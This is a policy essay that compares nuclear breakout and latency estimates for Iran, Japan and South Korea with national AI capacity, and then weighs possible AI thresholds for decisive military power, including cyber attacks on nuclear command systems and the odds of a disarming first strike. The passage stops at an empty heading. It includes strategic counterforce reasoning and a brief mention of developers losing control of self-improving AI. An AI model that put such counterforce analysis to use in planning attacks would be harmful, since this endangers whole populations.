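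On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency told its member states it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan. In March Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said the agency thought Iran was keeping a good deal of its 60 per cent uranium in the same tunnels. If both beliefs are correct, Iran has much of its best feed material close to a site meant for centrifuges. Inspectors have never been inside the plant, so they cannot tell whether it has any working centrifuges.

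Outsiders are worried about another underground site besides Isfahan. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes new alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz that President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike.

### Capacity without a decision

Iran's estimated breakout time fell by at least half between early 2019 and June 2020, but American officials saw no matching change in its intentions. In June 2020, the State Department reported that Iran was not engaged in the key activities needed to design and develop a nuclear weapon. Iran had told the IAEA about each breach of the 2015 agreement in advance, and said it would return to the limits if the other parties met their obligations, especially on sanctions. The Arms Control Association concluded that Iran was using the breaches as leverage.

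The association thought that relying too much on breakout estimates made it seem that Iran would inevitably seek a bomb and that technical limits could settle a political question. Such limits can lengthen the time a state needs, but they cannot erase its scientists' knowledge. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, testified in 2012 that Iran weighed costs and benefits in its nuclear decisions, which gave other countries opportunities to influence it.

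The same gap between capacity and intent appeared in 2025. In March, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Two months later, the official estimate was that breakout would probably take less than a week.

A measure of capacity is still useful because intentions can change faster than centrifuge plants and are harder for outsiders to observe. The American judgement in 2025 depended heavily on the decisions of Khamenei, who has since died. His son Mojtaba is now supreme leader. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, reports that Ali Shamkhani, a former defence minister who advised the elder Khamenei, said on Iranian television in October 2025 that if he could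 go back to the 1990s he would support developing a bomb.

In November 2026 Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former senior judiciary official, said that Iran might enrich uranium to 90 per cent for propulsion systems, and that this need not mean building a bomb. Stephen N R notes in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that these remarks were not an official decision. Two men's comments are weak evidence of policy, but they suggest that interest in a bomb may have grown after the strikes, even though the strikes destroyed much of Iran's capacity to make one.

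### What officials said in June 2025

On 10 June 2025 General Michael Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, told Congress that Iran could produce its first 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in roughly a week and enough for up to ten weapons in three weeks. Two days later the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its nonproliferation obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. In the following week, officials and the press gave several other time estimates, which measured different things.

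| Source | What the estimate measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Kurilla, 10 June | Weapons-grade uranium for one bomb | About a week |
| Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, 13 June | A nuclear weapon | A few months to a year |
| American intelligence, as CNN reported on 17 June | A weapon that Iran could deliver to a target | Up to three years |
| Karoline Leavitt, White House press secretary, 19 June | A finished weapon | A couple of weeks |

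Kurilla's estimate and the one CNN reported are compatible, because enriching the uranium is only one step towards a weapon that Iran could deliver. Leavitt's figure is hard to reconcile with either. She gave about the same time for a finished bomb as Kurilla gave for several bombs' worth of uranium, which left almost no time for weaponization.

Israel and the American agencies largely agreed on how much uranium Iran had and how fast it could enrich it, but they disagreed about weaponization and intent. Netanyahu said that in recent months Iran had taken unprecedented steps to turn its uranium into weapons, whereas the American agencies saw no decision to build a weapon. Both sides could have calculated the breakout time from the IAEA's published figures, but the result could not have shown who was right. The United States joined the attack on 22 June.

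### The uranium since the strikes

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. They also ended the inspections that had provided the figures for outside estimates. The IAEA's last figure was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs at 42 kg each. In June 2026 the agency reported that it could not give any information on the stock's "current size, composition or whereabouts", according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026).

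The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that 265 to 287 kg of the uranium may still be buried at Isfahan, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). That is enough for about six bombs. Up to 80 kg could be at Fordow, although nobody has independently confirmed this, and the rest is probably at Natanz. Most of the material is gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could move hundreds of kilograms without large vehicles if it could get into the tunnels. American intelligence agencies reportedly think Iranian staff can reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow access point, although the site is under continuous surveillance.

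These estimates help explain why the IAEA's figure still appears in news reports more than a year after inspectors last verified it. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations told *The New York Times* in 2026 that Iran's capability was "largely still there". The IAEA can't confirm whether she is right.

### "A week away" in February 2026

On 21 February 2026, as Trump considered another attack, his envoy Steve Witkoff told Fox News that Iran was enriching uranium up to 60 per cent and was "probably a week away from having industrial-grade bomb-making material" (Penley, 2026). The official estimate in May 2025, before the strikes, was almost the same. Trump said in June 2025 that the strikes had "obliterated" three nuclear sites. By November 2025 the White House was saying that they had "significantly degraded" the programme, according to a PolitiFact fact-check (Sherman,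 2026).

The Jerusalem Post replied that Witkoff had described a theoretical possibility. It said Iran had no access to its enriched uranium, no machines to enrich it and no weapons programme. If so, Witkoff's one-week estimate left out the time Iran would need to dig out the uranium and install centrifuges. CSIS had earlier estimated one to three months for an Iran that could reach its stock and had thousands of centrifuges in storage. Witkoff's figure would have been reasonable if Iran had a working cascade that the strikes had missed, but he offered no public evidence of one.

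In RUSI's *Trump said he 'obliterated' Iran's nuclear program* (2026), Darya Dolzikova, a researcher at the London think tank, argues that even a breakout time of one week would not settle the matter, because Iran would still have to build a warhead and mount it. She adds that military strikes on nuclear programmes are not always decisive.

The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, a week after Witkoff's interview. It is unclear how much the breakout claim influenced the decision. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* argues that Trump had probably chosen war by the end of the third round of talks in Geneva, and that Witkoff had contributed to Trump's impatience with diplomacy. It also notes that the annual American threat assessment, published in March, did not indicate that Iran had decided to build a weapon or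 had restarted the work needed to build one.

### Inspectors still shut out

The war has made the calculation harder still. Strikes have hit nuclear facilities again since February (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal to end the fighting in June but gave conflicting accounts of whether inspectors would return. Grossi welcomed Iran's pledge not to build a weapon but said "intentions are not enough" without strong verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). By 10 July, Trump was saying that talks would continue but the ceasefire was over (CNA, *Trump says US agreed to Iran's request to continue talks*, 2026).

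On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, thought the council was unlikely to take concrete action because Russia and China have vetoes. In November Iran told the agency that it could not discuss resuming inspections while Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister suggested that the requests for access could be meant to find out how well American weapons had worked.

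In the three months before the IAEA board's November meeting, inspectors visited only one Iranian nuclear site, the undamaged power station at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent. Visits there can't help them account for the missing 440.9 kg. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the stock for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). If inspectors return, they will have to resume counting and also work out whether any material was removed while they were away.

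The war had not ended by early December. The United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume strikes, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

Without inspections, analysts can still calculate a range of breakout times. If Iran can reach its 60 per cent enriched uranium and has one working cascade of modern centrifuges, it could have enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about three weeks. If it has the cascade but only natural uranium, it would need more than five years. If it has no working cascade, the time depends on how fast it can build or install one. The range can help a government decide where to look, because it shows that finding the uranium matters more than refining the formula, but it cannot support a claim that Iran is a week away.

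For AI, as for nuclear weapons, a short breakout time means little unless someone has recently verified the inputs, and it covers only one of the steps between having a capability and using it.

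## Nuclear latency and its counterpart in AI

Breakout estimates describe a rush to build a bomb, but most states that could build one have never tried. Their standing capacity still affects how other governments treat them, and scholars of nuclear latency study which states have it and what they gain from it. Frontier AI is also a standing capacity, because companies already have the models and chips and use them every day.

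### Which states count as latent

Political scientists used to measure latency by a country's general industry. They looked at steel output, electricity and chemical engineers, and used research reactors as a stand-in for the ability to make fissile material. On one such scale, Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela had the highest possible score in 2001, although none of them could make fissile material.

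Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted enrichment and reprocessing plants instead, because getting fissile material is the hardest step in building a bomb. They began with the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, searched the public record on each, and included a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it. They found 241 plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. Ten of those countries went on to build nuclear weapons.

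In their main analysis, they count any country with one working plant as latent, however small the plant. This is generous, since 40 per cent of the plants were laboratories, and some could make only tiny amounts of plutonium. Fuhrmann's later book distinguishes partial latency (gram quantities) from full latency (enough for at least one bomb). In a review of the book, Lodgaard, of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, gives the totals as 13 countries that reached partial latency, ten that reached full latency and ten that built weapons.

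The number of nuclear plants a state has doesn't explain why it built them. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite described nuclear hedging, a strategy between pursuing a bomb and giving one up. He used it to help explain why the many nuclear states that forecasters such as C. P. Snow expected in the 1960s never appeared. Many governments had stopped partway or turned back, and he attributed this mostly to the United States creating a political climate that rewarded restraint.

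Most scholars use "latency" for the technical capacity to build a nuclear weapon, whatever the state's motive. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, reserve the word for capacity that a state builds up without planning a weapons option. They place latency at the bottom of a scale that includes rough times to a weapon.

| Position | What the state has | Time to a weapon |
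|---|---|---|
| Latency | General technical capacity, no weapons plan | More than two years |
| Hedging | A deliberate option that it can still reverse | More than six months |
| Threshold | A programme covering fissile material, basic weapon design and delivery | Three to six months |
| Device nearly ready | Separate parts for a crude first weapon | Weeks |
| Weapons almost ready | Finished cores and explosive packages, stored apart | Hours to days |

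In Levite and Dalton's view, a state has passed the threshold once it makes cores and weapon components, even if it never assembles them. Below that point the signs are harder to interpret, and at the lowest levels a purely commercial programme can look the same as one run by a state that secretly wants to build weapons.

### What latency does for a state

In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned that his country would build atomic weapons if anyone attacked it. Yugoslavia had only a small reprocessing facility. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the opening chapter of Fuhrmann's 2024 book, uses the case to introduce three ways a state without nuclear weapons can deter others. It can threaten to acquire weapons, which its rivals would dislike even if it never used them. It can threaten to build a bomb during a long war and use it. Or it can be so close to a bomb that rivals can't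 rule out that it already has one.

Each of these has weaknesses. The punishment comes late, carrying it out harms the state that does so, and the threat may provoke an attack. Iraq began a crash programme in August 1990, hoping to have a bomb by April 1991. American commanders worried that it might already have one, but the coalition attacked in January 1991.

Fuhrmann and Tkach tested whether latency keeps a state out of conflict. For pairs of states in each year from 1945 to 2000, they estimated the chance that one would start a militarised dispute with the other. Such disputes include threats and displays of force as well as fighting. The chance was nearly 40 per cent lower if the potential target was latent. This held after they accounted for active bomb programmes. They called the findings far from definitive, because latent states may avoid disputes for other reasons.

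Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, were much more pessimistic. They found no significant deterrent effect on violent disputes, and found that latent states were more likely to face American sanctions. They concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". The two studies may be compatible if latency discourages minor threats but does little to prevent fighting.

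In *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) argues that the effect of latency depends on what the state seems to want. He used a larger set of about 250 sites in 33 countries and compared how pairs of rivals voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010, before and after one of them became latent. If the latent state showed restraint, the rivals' foreign policies became 8 to 12 per cent more alike for at least six years. If it was racing for a bomb, they became 10 to 32 per cent less alike. Restrained programmes were also associated with fewer international crises, and unrestrained ones with arms races and a significant risk of preventive attack.

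This would explain why studies that group all latent states together disagree. But outsiders often can't tell whether a programme is restrained until long afterwards. Former Iranian president Rafsanjani said that once Iran had mastered the fuel cycle, attacking it would be foolhardy. Israel attacked in June 2025, although American intelligence agencies had seen no decision by Iran to build a weapon. Fuhrmann's theory predicts that a restrained state will be safe only if its rivals believe it is restrained.

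Latency can also help a state bargain. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, studied governments that threatened to move towards a bomb to win concessions from Washington. Japan, for example, threatened to keep its civil nuclear programme unrestricted while seeking the return of Okinawa, and North Korea threatened to produce plutonium unless it received energy assistance. A government doing this has to convince Washington that it will go ahead if refused and stop if its demands are met. The threat is not believable if the government has too little technology, and the promise to stop becomes hard to believe if it has too much.

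Volpe found that the best position for gaining leverage is around the ability to make fissile material, so more capacity doesn't always bring more leverage. The pattern held in cases as different as South Korea, Japan and North Korea. His 2023 book also covers West Germany and Iran, according to New Books Network's *Tristan A. Volpe, "Leveraging Latency"*.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan has been able to separate plutonium since the 1970s, first at a plant at Tokai. A far larger plant at Rokkasho was designed to separate about eight tonnes a year. In recent years the government has reported a stock of about 45 tonnes, with more than eight tonnes in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The plutonium in Japan would be enough for about a thousand bombs at 8 kg each.

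Japan's plutonium comes from power reactors, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* explains that the IAEA treats almost all plutonium as usable in weapons. By that standard, Japan's breakout time is zero because it already has the material. Japan is closer to a bomb by this measure than Iran has ever been, yet no credible analyst thinks Japan has one.

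Estimates of how long Japan would take to build a nuclear weapon still vary widely. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Japan could build a crude device within a year. Some analysts think two years is more reasonable, and others say less than six months. Levite and Dalton say "a matter of months". Journalists sometimes call Japan a screwdriver's turn from a bomb, which Fuhrmann considers an exaggeration.

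The estimates differ because the only work Japan has left is weaponization, which the enrichment formula doesn't cover and inspectors don't measure. The IAEA's conversion time of one to three weeks assumes that a state has everything else ready, and there is no public evidence that Japan does. An analyst therefore has to guess how long Japan's engineers would need to design a weapon and make its explosives, and decide whether to estimate the time to a crude device or to a warhead that fits a missile. Those choices can easily change the estimate from six months to two years.

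Analysts also disagree about whether Japan means to use its latency, and its plants and plutonium are consistent with either view. A study published by IRSEM, the French defence ministry's research institute, argues that Tokyo cultivates its latency to restrain China and North Korea and to press Washington for stronger security guarantees. An official in Japan's defence ministry said he thought Japan would start the process of building nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile hit its soil, even without a nuclear warhead. Levite and Dalton find little public evidence of active plans for a weapons option, though Japan is reviewing its long-standing non-nuclear principles.

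South Korea has a large nuclear power industry but no industrial enrichment or reprocessing, and its nuclear agreement with the United States restricts both. In the early 1970s it tried to acquire a plutonium capability to stop American troops from leaving. The idea has returned as allies worry about American commitments. In November 2025 Washington said it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea.

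Levite and Dalton report that many South Korean politicians and some former officials now openly call for "nuclear latency", by which they mean the capability to develop weapons. By Volpe's reasoning, these calls would force South Korea to offer stronger assurances, because a plant that its own supporters describe as a weapons option is harder to present as a source of reactor fuel.

### Models, chips and engineers

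Pilat's *Exploring Nuclear Latency* lists the components of nuclear latency, including technologies, facilities, materials and expertise. Most of these have obvious counterparts in AI. The technologies are the models and the methods for training them, the facilities are data centres full of chips, and the expertise is the engineers' knowledge of how to make these work. Latent military power in AI would consist of these resources before anyone has organised them for war.

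Older measures of nuclear latency used general industrial indicators such as steel output, which were a poor guide to whether a country could make plutonium. A country's total number of computer scientists may be an equally poor guide to its access to frontier AI. Fuhrmann and Tkach got better results by counting the plants that produce fissile material, the scarce ingredient in a bomb. For AI, an analyst would similarly want to know who can train or run frontier models at scale, and would have to decide whether a country with one small data centre counts as latent.

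Private companies own most of this capacity in the United States. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, roughly estimates that the country has more than five million dedicated AI chips. Private American investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and the largest cloud companies spent several times that on AI infrastructure in 2025. The Pentagon's research, development and testing budget for 2025 was about $140 billion. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. The comparison is loose because companies' published figures don't separate the cost of developing AI from the cost of selling it.

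Private ownership also exists in uranium enrichment. German utilities own part of Urenco, a large European enrichment company, alongside the British and Dutch governments. But an enrichment company needs a state licence and inspectors keep accounts of its uranium, while an AI company mostly decides for itself what to build and whom to serve. Laird (2026), in a commentary also titled *AI and International Security*, points out that governments will benefit from this private effort without controlling its timing or priorities.

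### Measuring how fast a state could use private AI

Pruet and colleagues propose two measures for comparing countries. One, National Inference Compute, would be the rate at which a country can keep producing output from AI models at a given quality. Inference means running a trained model, and the output is usually counted in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The quality has to be fixed because a weak model can produce huge numbers of tokens that would be useless for a hard scientific problem.

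Compute Mobilization Latency would be the time from a government's decision to use computing for a national purpose until that capacity is online. This additional measure accounts for the possibility that a country might have far more computing power than its rival but have it scattered among companies that couldn't redirect it in a crisis.

They give no values for either measure, but an invented example shows why both matter. Suppose country A can produce 100 units of AI output a month but needs six months to mobilise that capacity, while country B can produce only 30 units a month but needs one month. Each country's capacity comes online all at once.

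| Months after both decide | Total output, country A | Total output, country B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 60 |
| 6 | 0 | 150 |
| 8 | 200 | 210 |
| 12 | 600 | 330 |

Although A has more than three times B's capacity, it is still behind after eight months. B would therefore have more AI available throughout a short war, which a comparison of chip counts alone would not show. In a longer contest, A's greater capacity would put it ahead, and by the end of the year it would have produced nearly twice as much as B.

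In a country that already has millions of AI chips, mobilisation would depend mostly on organisation, much as Iran's breakout time by 2025 depended mostly on how fast technicians could connect centrifuges.

The government would first need legal authority over the companies. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. The government would then need the model weights, or a guarantee that the company would keep running the model on its behalf. Engineers would have to move commercial work off the chips and connect the data centres to classified military networks, and many of them would need security clearances. If a company refused or its staff resigned, the government could own the data centres but lack the people to run them.

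Forbidding a company to release a model is much easier than putting the model to military use, because a ban requires only an enforceable order. A government's ability to block a release within days is therefore weak evidence of how quickly it could use the same model militarily.

Governments can prepare in peacetime to mobilise faster by signing standby contracts, giving engineers security clearances and building secure connections to commercial data centres. These preparations would be close to what Levite called hedging, since they are deliberate and reversible. An analyst could try to measure them country by country, but nobody does so systematically yet. Laird notes that nobody tracks either of the two measures nearly as closely as governments track nuclear stockpiles.

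Mobilization latency also covers only part of the time that matters. It excludes the time the government takes to decide, which might be longer than the mobilization itself, and the time armed forces need to learn to use the capacity once it is online.

### AI has no step to hold back from

A latent nuclear state refrains from a specific act. Japan, for example, has plutonium but does not make bomb cores. Making them would break its treaty promises, and other governments would know what the act meant if they found out. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, still calls latency a "slippery" concept, but he accepts that states seem to gain some deterrence from being close to a weapon.

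AI has no equivalent of the bomb core. Pruet and colleagues estimated that roughly one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models in early 2026. The chips that serve these users could also plan a military supply operation or search for flaws in an enemy's software, possibly with the same model. A government that moved a small share of this capacity to military work would not cross any threshold that a treaty or an inspector recognises. Outsiders might notice if it took half the country's chips, because customers would lose their service, but they probably wouldn't notice if it took a twentieth.

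Much of what scholars have found about latency therefore doesn't carry over to AI. The benefits Fuhrmann describes went to states that convinced their rivals they weren't racing for a bomb. A leading AI state has no comparable way to reassure its rivals, since its companies improve their models for commercial reasons whatever the government intends. The bargains Volpe describes worked because a state could offer to give up an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Few governments would offer to give up a technology their whole economy uses, and a rival would struggle to check that they had kept the promise.

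Deterrence by doubt applies more easily to AI. Pruet and colleagues warn that advances inside a small data centre may be almost impossible to see from outside, so a rival may not know what a country's AI can already do. The danger of preventive attack also applies. In their simplest scenario, one state is permanently behind in AI and must choose between waiting and trying to cripple the leader's programme. It loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but attacking becomes more tempting if the leader might suddenly gain a decisive advantage. A nuclear state in the leader's position could calm its rival by letting inspectors confirm that it had stopped short of making weapons, but an AI leader and its rival would first have to agree on what counts as stopping short.

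## Choosing the AI threshold to count towards

AI has no equivalent of the significant quantity, so an analyst has to choose the end point, and different end points could give very different breakout times.

Many writers call the end point a decisive strategic advantage, but they define it differently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote Nick Bostrom's definition, an advantage big enough for "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the state must be able to keep its position indefinitely. Pimpale's definition, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, is less demanding: a state has the advantage if it can knock out every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. This definition is the closest to decisive military power as defined here, and the easiest to turn into a list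 of capabilities a state would need.

### The first bomb as a test case

The nuclear threshold isn't decisive either. A single bomb gives a state little military power, since a test would use it up and a missile might not be able to carry it.

The United States could not dictate to the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, even though it was the only country with nuclear weapons. In a March 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said American leaders held back partly because they thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack and because they did not want to start another war. But the episode is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because the country had no plutonium bombs ready to use in 1947.

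Governments still count towards one bomb's worth of uranium, partly because a weapon could follow fairly soon. Similarly, an AI threshold that isn't decisive could be useful if decisive power would soon follow. For each candidate threshold, an analyst can ask whether it can be defined and tested for, and whether reaching it would be decisive.

| Candidate threshold | Can it be defined? | Can anyone test for it? | Would it be decisive? |
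|---|---|---|---|
| AI that fully automates AI research | Roughly | The developer can; rivals can't | Not by itself |
| Cyber capability that disables a rival's forces | Only for named systems and a set period | Partly, on replicas | Probably not by itself |
| Ability to destroy a rival's nuclear forces or intercept the survivors | Yes, once leaders decide how much damage they would accept | Only in parts | Probably |
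| Industrial lead in autonomous weapons | Yes, as numbers of weapons | Yes, mostly from outside | Doubtful against a nuclear state |

### Why a small lead might be enough

The argument for setting the threshold at a small lead is that AI could speed up weapons research enormously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, imagined in *The Free World Must Prevail* (Situational Awareness, June 2024) that billions of automated scientists and engineers would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, a two- or three-year lead in AI would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress.

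Aschenbrenner thought the United States had a technological lead of about that size over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition beat Iraq's army, the world's fourth-largest, in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner thought that if AI improved itself fast enough, a lead of only months could be decisive, even against a state with nuclear weapons.

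The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang made a similar case in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. In their TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they argued that the first nation with AI able to automate AI research could gain an expanding lead. They also argued that a country close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people in almost every field, would be an emergency for its rivals, who might threaten sabotage.

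The Gulf War comparison has two weaknesses. The coalition already had stealth aircraft and guided bombs in service, whereas a state with a lead in AI models could at first only design better weapons, not field them. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. The war shows what a large lead in fielded weapons can do to a conventional army, but it is poor evidence about a war with Russia or China.

### AI that automates AI research

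An analyst could define this threshold as the point at which a developer's models would keep improving just as fast without its human researchers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. But a developer may automate coding well before it automates the choice of experiments, so analysts could disagree about whether it had reached the threshold.

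The developer could run the test on itself, but a rival could not check its answer. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still doubted the result. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that outsiders are unlikely to get a comparable signal when a rival deploys its first superintelligence, and that people may take time to recognise a superintelligence even after it exists.

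Automated research would not defeat anyone by itself, just as an enrichment plant, its closest nuclear counterpart, is not a weapon. How much it would help depends on how long the leader could keep rivals from having it too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a rival could steal the model's weights. Most observers put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A thief with enough chips and skilled staff would also have the automated researchers. Very fast self-improvement would also make the developer more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would have the advantage.

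This threshold is therefore more useful as an early marker than as an end point. Reaching it could shorten the time a state needs to reach any of the others.

### Disabling a rival's forces by cyber attack

A claim that a state could "disable a rival's forces" means little unless it specifies which systems would fail and for how long. The most important targets would be the networks that carry orders to nuclear forces. Lalwani counts more than 150 American systems of this kind, from early-warning satellites to buried command posts, while the count in the Modern War Institute's essay is more than 250.

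Winter-Levy thinks cyber attack is the most plausible way for AI to weaken these networks. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that AI can find software flaws, which an attacker might use to confuse or delay an early-warning system. Pimpale thinks an outright hack of such a system is unlikely.

Governments can test a model's general hacking skill on simulated networks, but they can't test whether the model would succeed against a particular rival. Winter-Levy explains that trying malware on the rival's real network might look like the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker would have to build a replica instead, and these networks are so secret that the replica might be wrong. The attacker would also need lasting access to the real network, which the defender might discover.

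A successful cyber attack would also leave the missiles intact. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order retaliation if the commander concludes that the country has been destroyed. Russia has a semi-automatic system, Perimeter, for the same purpose. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says that states can also disconnect their nuclear command systems entirely from outside networks. Winter-Levy thinks a cyber attack might buy time to find and destroy launchers, so the ability to launch one matters most as part of a larger attack.

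### Destroying a rival's nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. A state that could take that ability away from its rivals would come closest to decisive military power.

Submarines are the hardest targets. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that some have collided underwater without detecting each other. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale proposes a large fleet of radar satellites, which can sometimes detect a moving submarine's wake. Laser satellites could find submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones would then follow them. The radar satellites could also track mobile missile launchers on land.

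A rival would respond, often cheaply. It can play recordings of submarines underwater, hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks or drive its launchers faster. AI could also help it hide, for example by generating fake satellite images. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome such countermeasures. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

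The attacker also has to succeed against every target at once. If a rival has 100 submarines and mobile launchers in total, and the attacker has the same independent chance, p, of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all is p¹⁰⁰.

A game-theory paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), gives the condition for a first strike to be worthwhile. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the rival, V the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of making the attempt. The strike breaks even when

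πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so V = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

If the cost of the attempt is small enough to ignore, the two formulas together give these results.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 100 | How much winning must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 168 times the damage from retaliation |
| 99% | 37% | 1.7 times |
| 99.9% | 90% | About a tenth |
| 99.99% | 99% | About a hundredth |

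An attacker that is 99 per cent reliable against each target will probably fail, while one that is 99.9 per cent reliable will probably succeed. Even then, the remaining one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation would deter most leaders.

In reality the errors would not be independent, because one good decoy might fool the tracking system everywhere, and then many weapons would survive instead of one or two. A single missile submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. The attacker also could not measure its own reliability, because it can't rehearse against a real fleet on patrol. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

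*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats a race to human-level AI differently from a nuclear standoff because it assumes that the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. The loser then couldn't retaliate, and waiting would make no one safer. But if the loser could still retaliate from submarines, the nuclear formula would apply to the AI race too. The paper therefore can't show whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, because it assumes that AI could.

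Leaders also disagree about how much retaliation would be unacceptable. Many academics think anything short of near-total success is useless, because a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, a doctrine under which losing two cities is very different from losing 20. An analyst who accepts damage limitation would set the threshold lower and estimate a shorter breakout time from the same facts.

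### The price of an interceptor

Missile defence could make an imperfect strike good enough by stopping the missiles that survive it, but it has usually been a losing investment. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the state being attacked can always afford to add more missiles than the other side can stop. He argues that AI could reverse this by doing most of the engineering. If interceptors cost $100,000 and the attacked state's missiles still cost $1 million, the AI leader could buy ten interceptors for the price of each missile.

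A fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold cut, but Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware only about tenfold by the mid-2030s. After a tenfold cut, an interceptor would cost the same as a missile, and the rival could regain the advantage with decoys, which are much cheaper than either.

Even a tenfold cut in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spent 31 to 51 per cent of their money on building and launching rockets and the rest on research and administration. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require the cost of building and launching to fall by at least two-thirds.

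Pimpale partly answers this by pointing out that many components are expensive mainly because of research and testing. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. A tenfold cost reduction is therefore possible, but it depends on similar savings across most components.

Cheap interceptors would still not stop every kind of attack. Winter-Levy notes that Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy territory. IAPS expects that an attempt to disable a rival's arsenal would probably leave some weapons intact, possibly dozens of warheads.

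### An industrial lead in autonomous weapons

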